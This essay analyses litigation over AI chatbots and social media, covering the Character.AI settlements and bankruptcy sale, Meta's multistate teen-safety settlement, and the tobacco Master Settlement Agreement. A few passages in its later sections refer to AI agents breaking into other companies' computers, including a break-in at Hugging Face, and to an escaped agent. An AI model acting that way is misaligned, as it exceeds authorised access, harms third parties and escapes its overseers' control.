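The settlements came about six weeks after the deadline for the limits. On January 6, 2026, the parties to a Texas case asked the court to pause it because they had reached a settlement that would probably resolve similar cases too, according to Mealey's *Parties Seek Stay After Possible Settlement Of AI Chatbot Suit* (2026). By the next day, filings showed agreements in five cases in Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google were parties to the agreement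 with Garcia.

Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* quotes the Florida filing, which described a "mediated settlement in principle to resolve all claims between them". The filings did not disclose the amounts, how the defendants would divide them, or whether the company had promised the families anything about its product, such as keeping the limits on minors.

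JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause. Judges still had to approve the settlements, according to Associated Press' *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026). A judge reviewing a settlement involving a child usually asks whether it is fair to that child, not whether the product is now safe for other children.

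Even if Character.AI did promise the families to keep minors out of open-ended chats, the promise would be hard to enforce. A family would have to notice a breach and then would normally have to file a new lawsuit, in which it could rarely show a financial loss. Parents of other users normally could not sue to enforce a contract they had not signed, even if they learned of it.

### Why a family may settle for money

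Garcia, who is a lawyer, wanted more than compensation. In an interview for Futurism's *Did Google Test an Experimental AI on Kids, With Tragic Results?*, she said she wanted parents to understand how much intimate information their children had given the company. But she could still have lost, because the May 2025 ruling had left the First Amendment question open and an appeals court could have ended the case years later.

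A trial would also have been painful for families. Defendants in these cases look for other causes of the injury, so families can expect questions in open court about the child's medical history, school life and relationships at home.

A family might have a 40 percent chance of winning $15 million after three more years of litigation. The expected value is $6 million, but the family would most likely get nothing, so many families would reasonably accept $5 million now. If the company instead offered $4 million and a public promise to keep its limits on minors, the family would give up $1 million to protect other people's children. A lawyer on a one-third contingency fee would give up about $333,000.

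The lawyer cannot make that sacrifice on the family's behalf. Under the professional rules in American states, the client decides whether to settle. A lawyer may think a trial would produce a valuable precedent, but must still tell the client about the offer and accept the client's decision. Bergman's organisation, the Social Media Victims Law Center, represented the plaintiffs in all five cases. If the defendants made a joint offer, each family would have had to agree to it in writing after learning what the others would receive. A family that refused to settle without a safety promise could not have made the others refuse too.

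The same rules do protect future plaintiffs in one respect. As part of a settlement, a company may not make a lawyer promise never to bring similar cases. The lawyer can therefore use the experience from one case in the next, though court orders may restrict the use of confidential documents.

### The case for and against confidentiality

Families have good reasons to want some privacy. Garcia's complaint described sexualised conversations between a chatbot and her 14-year-old son, and some other cases involve children who are still alive. Companies also have reasons to pay for silence. A published payment gives the next plaintiff a starting point for negotiations, and the public may treat it as an admission of guilt even when the company settled only to avoid legal costs. A ban on secrecy might therefore lead to smaller payments and fewer settlements.

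The strongest objection to confidential settlements is that they can leave other people exposed to the same danger. General Motors confidentially settled suits over fatal crashes before it recalled millions of cars with faulty ignition switches in 2014. Drivers of those cars could not act on what the lawyers had already learned.

Secrecy was less dangerous in the Character.AI cases because Garcia had described the alleged harm in a public complaint and in interviews. The main loss was probably evidence, since a trial would have revealed more about what Character.AI and Google knew. Other families may now have to obtain the same internal documents again.

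None of the reasons for keeping a settlement secret applies well to a promise about safety. The parties could keep the payment and the child's conversations private while publishing a clause that bars minors from open-ended chat. Publishing the clause would also make it more effective, because any user could then report a breach.

Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act already makes a promise of silence unenforceable if it conceals a public hazard, meaning something that has caused injury and is likely to cause more. The law might protect Garcia if she revealed something about a continuing danger, though it would not force her to publish her settlement. Character.AI could argue that its limits on minors had ended any hazard.

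A private settlement also cannot waive a state's right to sue. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies on January 8, 2026, two days after the parties announced the Texas settlement. The state asked for money and court-ordered changes to the company's practices, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Kentucky attorney general files lawsuit against Character AI*.

### A public promise about song lyrics

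Private plaintiffs did obtain a public conduct term from the AI developer Anthropic. Concord, Universal and other music publishers sued the company in October 2023, alleging that it had trained its Claude models on copyrighted lyrics and that Claude reproduced them for users. The publishers asked for a preliminary injunction, and in January 2025 Judge Eumi Lee approved a stipulation, a formal agreement between the parties, that resolved the part of the request about Claude's answers.

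Under the stipulation in *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*, Anthropic agreed to keep its existing guardrails against reproducing the publishers' lyrics and to apply them to new models and products. It may change the guardrails as long as they do not become materially less effective. If the publishers report in writing that the guardrails are failing, Anthropic must investigate and reply in detail, either explaining when and how it will fix the problem or stating clearly that it will not. Because Anthropic may refuse, the promise is weaker than a guarantee, but the publishers can take a refusal back to the judge.

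The parties continued to litigate over training after the agreement, and in March 2025 Lee declined to issue a preliminary injunction against Anthropic's use of lyrics to train its models.

This duty was fairly easy to write because the publishers can test it themselves by asking Claude for the lyrics to a song they own and comparing its answer with the real ones. The test takes minutes and hurts nobody. The publishers also have a lasting financial reason to test, whereas a bereaved family gains nothing personally from watching a chatbot for years. Anthropic already had the guardrails in place, so it probably gave up little by promising to keep them.

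Safety for vulnerable users is harder to define, partly because the same reply can help one person and harm another. A chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide might avoid giving dangerous advice, but it might also turn away someone who needs help. Harm may also build up over months of conversations that each look harmless.

Even good software for detecting users at risk would make many mistakes. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of an app's 20 million monthly users is at serious risk, and that the software identifies 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of everyone else. It would find 18,000 people at risk, miss 2,000, and wrongly flag almost 200,000. A company ordered to "protect users at risk" would not know from the order whether those results were good enough. A usable order would have to set acceptable error rates, and experts would disagree about what they should be.

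Some protections for vulnerable users avoid this problem. Character.AI could have promised to keep its ban on open-ended chat for minors, extend it to new products and answer written complaints about failures. Age checks would still make mistakes, but the promise would be about as definite as Anthropic's. If the January settlements contain no such clause, the difficulty of drafting one is a poor explanation for the omission.

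### What happened to the limits in bankruptcy

On October 12, 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, in which a court supervises the sale or reorganisation of a business. The filing made it urgent to know whether anyone could hold the company to its limits. Character.AI had been losing $8 million to $9 million a month, which it blamed on legal expenses and the high cost of computing power and AI talent, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. It planned to license technology to Disney for $20 million and find a buyer for the chatbot platform. Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026) reports that the company would shut the platform down if it found no acceptable buyer.

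Two days later, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the case warning that the company's protections for minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), an account of the notice, explains that the ban on open-ended chat applies only to users the company correctly identifies as minors and does not cover a feature called Stories.

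This is the best public evidence that the family settlements did not make the limits a lasting duty. Several of these states had investigated the company and negotiated with it, so they had good reason to ask whether it was already under any obligation. But the evidence is not conclusive, because the states may not have seen the confidential agreements.

The states also had evidence from tests. *Character.AI Could Sell Millions of Private Chats* (Ryan, 2026) reports that investigators for New York's attorney general recorded 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours on accounts registered to children aged 12 to 15. That is about 13 an hour, though the count depends on what the investigators considered harmful. The company disputed the attorney general's account of its safety practices and pointed to its age verification, content filters and limits on minors.

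The attorneys general wanted any buyer to use age checks that do not rely only on users' stated birthdates. They also asked for limits on minors' open-ended chats, safeguards for users in crisis, and the removal of characters that claim to be doctors, therapists or lawyers. They wanted all users to have a chance to delete their data before a sale, and the buyer to train models on chats only in ways users had validly agreed to. A judge could easily check whether a character calls itself a doctor, but "crisis safeguards" would need a more exact definition.

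Character.AI's court-approved *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) explained that the company wanted to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims against them. In such a sale, creditors generally collect from the sale proceeds, not from the buyer. This makes the assets more valuable, but it also means the seller's promises may not bind the buyer.

| Source of protection | What is public | Would it bind a buyer? |
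|---|---|---|
| The company's own limits on minors | It announced an end to open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25, 2025 | No; the buyer could lift them |
| The family settlements | No terms about the company's conduct | Probably not, unless the buyer took over the contracts |
| State law | California's SB 243, for example, requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts but does not ban open-ended chat with minors | Yes, as it binds any other operator |
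| Conditions in the court's sale order | The states' requests | Yes, if the judge adopted them |

The bankruptcy filing also automatically paused private suits against the company, including those brought by families, but not necessarily suits against Google or the founders. States can generally continue suits that enforce public safety and consumer laws, but they have to collect any money through the bankruptcy.

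In October, nine months after the parties announced the settlements, CNA described settlements with five families, presumably the same five cases, as still "preliminary". Families whom Character.AI had not yet paid would probably have to share what was left with its other ordinary creditors. Google is not bankrupt, so anything it had agreed to pay should be safer.

### The states and the sale

In November Judge Brendan Shannon approved the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, who independently reviews how a sale would affect customers' data. The company's privacy policy was ambiguous about whether it could sell that data, according to Crowell & Moring's *Ambiguous Privacy Policy Compels Judge to Appoint Privacy Ombudsman in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). One chatbot had apparently told a user that anything shared would stay "just between you and me." Sullivan (2026) reports in *Character.AI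 Gets Ch. 11 Ombudsman To Protect Data Privacy* that Shannon chose the company's narrower description of the ombudsman's job over the states' broader one. Bankruptcy law has no comparable procedure for making a product safer for its next users.

On November 20 a coalition that had grown to 42 attorneys general formally objected to the sale. The sale involved more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). The states objected that the proposed contract did not require the buyer to honour existing privacy commitments or users' deletion requests, as IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* reports. The contract did exclude data the company was legally required to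 delete before closing, according to Exame's *Character.AI tem leilão marcado e oferta inclui chats* (2026).

The states also objected on safety grounds, arguing that the company could not transfer the platform without the safeguards that consumer protection and companion-chatbot laws require (Athrappully, 2026, *We Do Not Sell Your Personal Information*). They relied on a federal statute that makes a bankrupt company obey state law while it manages its property. This is a good argument for protections that state law already requires, but a weaker one for making a buyer keep a voluntary ban that goes further.

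The lead bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was one day old when Character.AI selected it. Shannon accepted it as the opening bidder on November 24, after the parties disclosed that a fund called Octave was financing it. It won the auction for the platform with $24.7 million in cash, plus other benefits that brought the total to about $32 million, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*.

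The states got part of what they wanted. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said it would not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18. But the states had warned that the company had probably classified many minors as adults, so some children's conversations could still reach the buyer. The exclusion also does not prevent a minor from opening a new account after the sale. The announcement described Smirks and Pangs as "committed to maintaining" high safety and privacy standards, but that statement does not give the states a contract to enforce.

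According to *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* (Geoghegan, 2026), the states and the ombudsman asked on December 3 to delay the sale hearing by seven days. Shannon had set the hearing for December 7 and 8, and had not approved the sale by the time of the request.

States have obtained conditions from a buyer in bankruptcy before. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe sold its business in 2025, some states reached arrangements with the company and the buyer while others continued to object, according to an opinion of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri. The judge approved the sale. If Shannon makes the limits on minors a condition of the Character.AI sale, the new owner will have a public duty to keep them, which a court will be able to enforce.

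## Settling with many states at once

The 42 attorneys general who objected to the Character.AI sale negotiated as a group. States have used the same approach against far richer companies. In August 2026, Meta promised 48 states up to $18 billion and many changes for teenage users of Facebook and Instagram. The model for such deals is the 1998 Master Settlement Agreement between 46 states and the largest American cigarette makers.

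### How the bargaining works

An attorney general can sue only for one state, but a national product is much the same everywhere, so most of the evidence about it is useful to every state. States that pool their cases can share experts, witnesses and documents. A few lead states usually run the case and negotiate, and the others then decide whether to accept the settlement. Pooling helps small states most, since few of them could afford years of litigation alone against a company like Meta.

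In October 2023, 42 attorneys general sued Meta on the same day, 33 in one federal complaint, according to The Roanoke Star's *Miyares Joins 41 Attorney's General in Legal Action Against Meta* (2023). The other nine sued in their own states. The federal complaint went to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland, who was already handling many private suits over social media and young people. She scheduled the first trial for only four of the states: California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey. This is a bellwether trial, whose result helps both sides estimate what the remaining cases are worth.

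A coalition of states cannot bind a state that disagrees with it. New Mexico took Meta to trial alone, Texas negotiated a separate deal, and Florida refused to settle.

A defendant still wants as many states as possible in one settlement. Suppose a company faces 48 separate trials and has a 90 percent chance of winning each. If the results are independent, its chance of winning all 48 is less than 1 percent, and a single loss could force it to redesign its product. One settlement also gives the company one set of rules, so it does not have to build a different app for each state. But the last few states can ask for more because the company wants so badly to finish.

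The two sides can trade money for conduct terms because they value them differently. If a time limit for teenagers would cost a company $2 billion in lost advertising, and the states would accept $3 billion less to get it, both sides gain by including it. If the limit would cost the company $4 billion, it would rather pay the extra $3 billion. The cost depends partly on competitors. If teenagers locked out of Instagram open TikTok instead, Meta loses the advertising and the teenagers may be no better off.

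### What courts decided before Meta settled

New Mexico alone won the $942 million in earlier victories over Meta that press accounts sometimes credit to the states. In March 2026 a jury there set a penalty of $375 million in a case about Meta's failure to protect children from online predators (Claims Journal, 2026). In August a judge added $567 million after ruling that Meta had created a public nuisance (Fortune, 2026).

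The Los Angeles verdict against Instagram and YouTube came the day after the New Mexico jury's, according to Tech Daily's *Meta Loses Two Landmark Cases, Paving the Way for More Lawsuits*. The plaintiff in Los Angeles was a 20-year-old woman, but the jury accepted the argument about addictive design that the states were also making. In May Meta settled another case that was due for trial in Oakland on June 12, so its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not have to testify in it.

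In June Rogers refused to end the states' case before trial. She found real disputes about whether Meta had deceived the public, whether its design was harmful and what it knew about users under 13, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). She also ruled that, if the federal children's privacy law applied, Meta had not met the law's parental notice and consent requirements. This ruling removed one of Meta's defences to a claim that most of the states shared.

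The trial opened on August 18. Daily Journal reports that jurors heard from two Meta whistleblowers and a psychology expert, and that the parties settled just after Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, began testifying. As a result, no court decided whether Meta had broken the law in those four states.

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, said his state's fight had translated "into a nationwide settlement". The timing supports him, but the *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026) says the parties had been negotiating for more than two years, so the talks began well before either verdict. The verdicts probably affected how much Meta would offer and when. New Mexico's award comes to about $450 per resident, which would be roughly $150 billion if applied to the whole country.

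Meta's $18 billion comes to about $57 per resident of the states that settled, an eighth of New Mexico's figure. This comparison somewhat overstates New Mexico's advantage, because an appeals court could still reduce or overturn its award, while Meta has promised to pay the other states and cannot appeal.

### What Meta agreed to

The main agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and is worth up to $17.1 billion. Texas's separate settlement of more than $1 billion brings the total to about $18 billion. Meta admits no wrongdoing.

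Meta will pay over ten years. About $12.7 billion goes to the participating states, and the other $5.3 billion depends on TikTok and YouTube adopting similar measures and making payments of their own (de Andres and Alacaci, 2026, *Meta agrees to pay up to $18B*). This condition gives the states a large financial reason to pursue those two companies next. If they also settle, Meta pays more but loses fewer teenagers to them.

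Some of the product changes also become stricter if competitors agree to similar terms. The table is based on *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

| Subject | What Meta must do for users under 18 | If other platforms agree to similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use | Stop access after two hours unless a parent lifts the limit | One hour |
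| Night use | Block access from midnight to 6 a.m. unless a parent lifts the block | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Notifications | Block them by default from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours | No change announced |
| Likes | Stop displaying the number of likes or reactions | No change announced |
| Image filters | Remove filters that imitate cosmetic procedures | No change announced |
| Feed | Offer one that no algorithm has personalised | No change announced |
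| Reports of harmful content | Respond to 90 percent within six hours | No change announced |

Most of these terms avoid the vagueness that defeated the FTC's order against LabMD. For example, anyone with a teenager's account can check whether Instagram opens at 1 a.m. A few are vaguer, such as the promise to "maintain, review, and improve" existing safety measures for teenagers' content.

The age term was harder to draft, because none of these limits works if a 14-year-old can pass as an adult. Meta must try to detect users under 18 and remove those under 13. The judgment sets numerical accuracy limits for these checks, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture*. A settlement can therefore specify acceptable error rates, although estimating someone's age is simpler than recognising that a user is in danger.

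California's summary of the settlement lists no terms on AI chatbots. The settlement mostly covers the features challenged in the 2023 lawsuit. Meta had already announced in January 2026 that it would block teenagers from using its AI characters until an updated version was ready, Fine Day Radio reports. It left its general AI assistant available to them. Unless the detailed terms on teenagers' content also apply to chatbots, Meta can lift that block as freely as Character.AI could have lifted its own limits.

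An independent auditor will review Meta's compliance and can report concerns to a committee of up to six attorney general offices. Meta must write a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding, according to Tech Policy Press. Most of the obligations last ten years.

The settlement is a consent judgment, so a breach can be contempt of court. The parties asked Rogers to approve it, citing an appeals court's view that a settlement negotiated at arm's length is presumptively valid. PPC Land reports that Rogers questioned them for a morning and raised concerns about ways around the parental controls, but entered the judgment the same day. That is very quick for rules that will govern teenagers' accounts for a decade, though she had supervised the litigation for years and did not need to learn the facts from the motion.

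### The tobacco agreement

Mississippi brought the first of the states' tobacco cases in 1994. Earlier suits by smokers had nearly always failed, partly because juries thought smokers had chosen the risk. Mississippi instead sued for its own costs in treating sick smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The argument about choice was much weaker against the state, which had not chosen the risk, and most other states went on to file similar suits.

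In June 1997 state lawyers and the tobacco companies announced a national deal worth $368.5 billion. They had negotiated it with few public health advocates present. The deal included federal regulation and limits on future private suits, so it needed an act of Congress, and the Senate abandoned the resulting bill a year later. Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota settled separately for about $40 billion. In November 1998 the other 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement, which left out most of the terms that had required an act of Congress.

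The four companies that first signed, Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard, sold more than 95 percent of American cigarettes. They were to pay an estimated $206 billion over the first 25 years, and the payments continue for as long as they sell cigarettes in the United States. The payments rise with inflation and fall when sales fall. If shipments drop 10 percent, the main annual payment drops by nearly 10 percent before the inflation adjustment.

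The companies also agreed to stop using cartoons in advertising, advertising on billboards and public transport, and selling cigarette-branded clothing. They closed the industry's lobbying and research bodies, published millions of internal documents and paid for a new foundation to discourage young people from smoking. In 2001 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down Massachusetts rules that would have kept outdoor tobacco advertising away from schools and playgrounds. The companies had therefore agreed to broader limits on outdoor advertising than the state could impose by regulation.

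The main commercial problem was that other manufacturers could stay out of the agreement, avoid the payments and sell cheaper cigarettes. The agreement dealt with this by putting the states' money at risk. If the participating companies lost more than two percentage points of market share, and an economic firm found that the agreement was a significant cause, their payments to the states could fall by three percent for each further point. A loss of six points, for example, could cut the payments by 12 percent.

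A state could protect its share of the money by passing and diligently enforcing a law that requires manufacturers outside the agreement to make deposits on their sales. For every cigarette sold, they must deposit roughly as much as the signers pay into an account that stays frozen for 25 years, in case the state wins a judgment against them. All 46 states passed such a law. Smaller companies could also join the agreement, and those that joined within 90 days paid nothing on sales up to about their existing market share.

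### What happened to smoking and to the money

The clearest effect was on prices. The largest manufacturers raised the wholesale price by 45 cents a pack as soon as the states signed, when a pack cost a little over $2. Economists commonly estimate that a 10 percent price increase reduces cigarette purchases by about 4 percent, so this increase alone would have reduced them by about 8 percent. Through the higher price, smokers rather than shareholders paid most of the cost of the settlement. The economists Bulow and Klemperer argued in *The Tobacco Deal* (1998) that payments tied to sales work much like a cigarette tax.

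Smoking among high school students fell from 36 percent in 1997 to 6 percent in 2019, according to a federal survey. The agreement accounts for only part of the decline, because states also raised tobacco taxes and banned smoking indoors, and many teenagers later took up vaping instead. Farrelly and colleagues (2005) provide a better test of the agreement's effect. They compared places where young people had seen more and less of the "truth" advertising campaign, which was run by a foundation that the agreement paid for, and attributed about 22 percent of the fall in youth smoking between 1999 and 2002 to the campaign.

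The advertising limits seem to have achieved less. King and Siegel (2001) found that magazine advertisements for the brands most popular with young smokers still reached more than 80 percent of young people in 2000. The FTC found that the industry's spending on advertising and promotion rose from $6.7 billion in 1998 to $8.2 billion in 1999, much of it on discounts and payments to shops. The companies had given up only particular kinds of marketing and could spend the money on others.

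The agreement did not say how the states had to spend the money. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, found in 2007 that the states had put about 30 percent of the payments from 2000 to 2005 into health programmes and 23 percent into covering budget shortfalls. Only 3.5 percent went to reducing tobacco use. The Meta settlement earmarks much of California's money for addressing young people's mental health and related harms, but the state's legislature and governor make the final decision on how to spend it.

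### Whether AI developers fit the pattern

The tobacco and Meta settlements came out of similar conditions. The states had years of internal documents, and a great many people had been injured. The products changed slowly enough for lawyers to write rules about them, and a few companies had most of the market and enough money to pay.

Tobacco litigation uncovered tens of millions of pages of internal documents, some from the 1950s. The 2023 complaint against Meta ran to 233 pages and quoted internal research on how notifications affected teenagers' attention. Axios' *How Washington and other states say Meta knowingly hurt kids* (2023) reports that the complaint also alleged that Zuckerberg had vetoed a ban on plastic-surgery filters after the company consulted 21 independent experts. OpenAI has offered ChatGPT only since late 2022, so there are fewer years of documents to find. But the company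 stores conversations and logs its agents' actions, and these records can show what happened in an individual case far better than a tobacco company's memo could. California's dispute over its subpoena suggests that the states' main difficulty is getting these records.

Multistate settlements usually come after widespread harm, so they suit dangers that injure many people gradually much better than dangers that might cause a single disaster. Smoking killed more than 400,000 Americans a year, and thousands of individuals and school districts have sued over social media. OpenAI faces dozens of private suits and several by states, including those of October 2026. These suits are enough for serious talks about chatbots and children. There are too few victims for serious talks about losing control of a model, since the best-documented incident, the break-in at Hugging Face, had one main victim.

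**A stable product.** A ban on cigarette billboards made as much sense in 2020 as in 1998. Even so, the tobacco agreement did not cover e-cigarettes, and states had to bring new cases against Juul, which agreed in 2022 to pay 33 states and Puerto Rico about $438.5 million. Social media changes faster than cigarettes, but likes, notifications and endless feeds have been around for over a decade. AI changes faster still, and a settlement written in early 2023 would have covered what a chatbot writes but probably not agents that break into other companies' computers. A list of forbidden features might be obsolete before a judge approved the settlement, but lawyers could write lasting rules about age checks, reporting or outside audits.

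**Defendants able to pay.** Meta had revenue of $201 billion in 2025, so $18 billion over ten years is less than 1 percent of its revenue at that level. Its shares closed up about 1 percent on the day of the settlement, according to Arab News' *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with US states*. Google could afford a similar deal, but Character.AI was bankrupt nine months after its settlements with families. Cigarette makers could also raise prices to cover their settlement payments because addicted customers kept buying, while chatbot users can switch to a competitor if prices rise. Some developers publish models that anyone can download and run, and a company that signed a settlement could not recall those copies. States would also have little practical hold over a foreign developer with no American business.

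On this evidence, a multistate settlement over chatbots and young users is realistic. The states have already agreed on many of their demands in the Character.AI case, and they could copy large parts of the Meta settlement, such as the age checks, night blocks and auditor, with little change. A similar settlement over how developers train and test frontier models would need a source of pressure other than a large number of injured users.

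### The case for this route

The strongest argument for bargaining with many states at once is that it can produce detailed national rules when Congress has not. Congress did not give the federal drug regulator authority over cigarettes until 2009, eleven years after the tobacco agreement. The states took 34 months to get from their complaint against Meta to a court order, and Bonta said that Meta would make the changes "within months". This is slow for AI, where several generations of models can appear in 34 months, but Congress may take longer or never act.

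The Meta deal's scope is also hard to match. It includes every state except Florida and New Mexico, and the participating attorneys general come from both parties. A settlement with one family usually protects nobody else. Because the states gave up only their own claims, individuals, schools and other public bodies can still sue Meta. The 1997 tobacco proposal would have limited such suits, which was one reason people opposed it.

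The settlement gives those plaintiffs little help, however. They cannot enforce it, and its terms create no legal standard of care outside the participating jurisdictions. A parent in Miami who sues Meta could point out that the company now blocks teenagers' use at night elsewhere, but could not cite the settlement as proof that the law requires such a block.

### Dependence, entrants and everyone's age

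Settlement payments can give states a financial interest in the company's success. In March 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion over its marketing of "light" cigarettes and to post a $12 billion bond if it wanted to appeal. The company warned that it might miss its April payment of about $2.6 billion to the states. Attorneys general who had sued Philip Morris a few years earlier then asked the court to reduce the bond, and the judge did.

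Many states had also borrowed against future payments. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, reported in 2014 that some of them had raised about $3 billion by selling bonds on which they would eventually owe $64 billion. A state in this position loses money when smoking falls faster than it expected.

Meta's guaranteed payments create less of this conflict because they do not depend on how much time teenagers spend on Instagram. The states still need Meta to stay solvent for ten years. If AI developers ever reach similar settlements, a fixed payment would be much safer than a share of revenue, which would give states a financial interest in the growth of the systems they were supposed to restrain.

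Critics also argue that these settlements protect large companies from new ones. The tobacco deposit laws raised costs for small manufacturers that no state had accused of anything, and courts rejected their antitrust challenges. Small companies still gained market share in the first years, partly because a gap in the laws let those that sold in only a few states recover most of their deposits. States then closed the gap. A similar deposit law would be more harmful in AI than in tobacco, because a new developer might have a safer product, while a new cigarette brand is about as deadly as an old one.

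A new social network has no obligations under the Meta settlement, so the terms may help it attract teenagers who want to stay online after midnight. But the settlement also gives Meta an advantage. The states released their child-privacy claims over the data Meta needs to build its system for detecting users under 13, as ComplexDiscovery explains. The release covers only Meta and the other parties named in the agreement, so all of those states could still sue a competitor that trained a similar system on similar data.

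Meta calls the terms a "new industry standard" and urges TikTok and YouTube to adopt them (Meta, 2026). This is consistent both with sincere concern for teenagers and with wanting competitors to bear the same costs.

The most serious objection may be that the settlement regulates people who were not part of the dispute. Meta has to estimate the age of every user, including adults, to identify the teenagers. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, considers this a threat to users' rights. It also objects that Meta must now collect and keep more information about teenagers, when the states should have pressed it to collect less. EFF fears that attorneys general could use the terms on "age inappropriate content" to restrict information about sexuality, reproductive health care and abortion, which Meta has sometimes blocked by mistake. A state legislature considering the same rules would normally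 have held hearings where adults, teenagers and groups like EFF could object before the vote.

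## Bringing in the people and expert bodies a settlement affects

A settlement can become binding without such hearings. Judge Rogers questioned Meta and the states for a morning, but the adults whose ages Meta must now estimate had no separate representation in the case. The attorneys general represented them in principle but were also bargaining for the age checks.

A settlement of California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in could leave many more people out of the negotiations. Suppose OpenAI promised to record everything its agents do, keep the records for two years, and stop using any model that fails a test chosen by the state. The records might include users' conversations, and a hospital could lose a model it relied on overnight if the model failed the test. OpenAI's employees would have to work under the new rules, and researchers who could judge whether the test was useful might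 not hear about it until it was in the news. Competitors would have reason to worry too, because OpenAI told the Associated Press that it wants to work with Bonta's office on safety standards "for the entire industry".

American law gives outsiders like these several ways to object to a settlement but very few ways to stop one.

### Joining the case

Intervention means joining a lawsuit between others to protect one's own interest. In federal court, a person has a right to intervene if the case could damage that interest and nobody already in the case represents it adequately. A judge may also admit someone whose claim shares a legal or factual question with the case. Either way, the person has to ask promptly. California's rule is similar, and its courts look for a direct and immediate interest. Hugging Face could probably show one in the suit over the break-in, but someone who fears that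 an escaped agent might reach her laptop probably could not. Suits by a government are especially hard to join because many courts presume that the government already represents its residents.

An intervenor can submit evidence, argue and sometimes appeal, but cannot veto a settlement. In *Firefighters v. Cleveland* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that the judge had to hear the objections of a union that had intervened, but that the other parties could settle without its consent. Those parties could not impose duties on the union or settle its claims for it. The settlement required nothing of the union, which could still sue over any right of its own.

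*Martin v. Wilks* (1989) protected people who had stayed out of a case. Birmingham, Alabama, had settled discrimination claims in 1981 by agreeing to hire and promote more Black employees, including firefighters. White firefighters later sued, alleging that the city had passed them over because of their race. Their opponents argued that they had known about the earlier case and should have joined it. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that the white firefighters could sue. It reasoned that a judgment binds only the parties to a case, so parties who want to bind someone else must bring that person in. In 1991 Congress partly reversed this for job discrimination. People who had notice of a proposed employment order and a reasonable chance to object generally cannot challenge it later. The ruling still governs most other settlements.

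These rules help people who hold legal rights much more than people who merely have something to lose. If the hospital's contract guarantees access to a model, OpenAI might owe it damages for cutting it off, even if a settlement required the cut-off. In a 1983 case, an employer broke its union contract to comply with an agreement it had made with a federal agency, and the Supreme Court still made it compensate the workers. OpenAI therefore has a reason to consult its large customers before it signs a settlement. It has no similar reason to consult a ChatGPT user who dislikes longer record-keeping, unless OpenAI's terms of service or a privacy law gives that user a claim.

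### Hearings and comment periods

People can also give a court information or arguments without becoming parties. With a judge's permission, anyone can file a friend-of-the-court brief, though this brings no right to gather evidence or appeal. These briefs can also give other outsiders useful facts. Delaware's attorney general filed one in *Musk v. Altman* in December 2024, and San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) later cited it to show how OpenAI had rewritten its charitable purpose.

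Members of a class have stronger rights, because a class settlement binds them. The judge must find the settlement fair, reasonable and adequate. Members can object at a hearing, and in most cases about money they can leave the class and sue on their own. The company must notify state and federal officials, and the judge must then wait 90 days before giving final approval. In September 2025 Judge William Alsup withheld preliminary approval of Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors until the lawyers had explained more clearly how class members would learn of it and file claims.

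Objectors occasionally defeat a class settlement. In 2011 a New York judge rejected one between Google and authors over the company's scanning of books. He had received hundreds of objections, including some from foreign governments, from competitors such as Amazon and Microsoft, and from the U.S. Justice Department. The deal would have let Google sell books whose copyright owners had never come forward, and he thought Congress should decide whether to allow that. But a state's suit against an AI developer has no class, so none of these protections apply.

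FTC consent orders and federal civil antitrust settlements come with a public comment period. In an antitrust case, the Justice Department must publish the terms for at least 60 days and respond to comments, and a judge then decides whether the settlement is in the public interest. The department received more than 30,000 comments on its settlement with Microsoft over Windows, yet the judge approved it in 2002 with few changes. Judges have limited room to reject a settlement or require changes. One judge refused to approve an earlier Microsoft settlement, but an appeals court reversed him in 1995, largely because he had considered practices that the government had not challenged.

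Neither procedure covers a settlement between a state and an AI developer. Bonta and OpenAI could agree on terms and ask the San Francisco judge to enter them the following week.

### Who represented public health in 1997

When state lawyers and the tobacco companies negotiated their national deal in the spring of 1997, the attorneys general invited Matthew Myers, a lawyer with the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids, who became the main public health advocate in the talks. Many other advocates learned of the talks from the press, and some accused him of making concessions he had no right to make. Myers thought the states would make a deal whether or not he took part, and that it would be better if he did.

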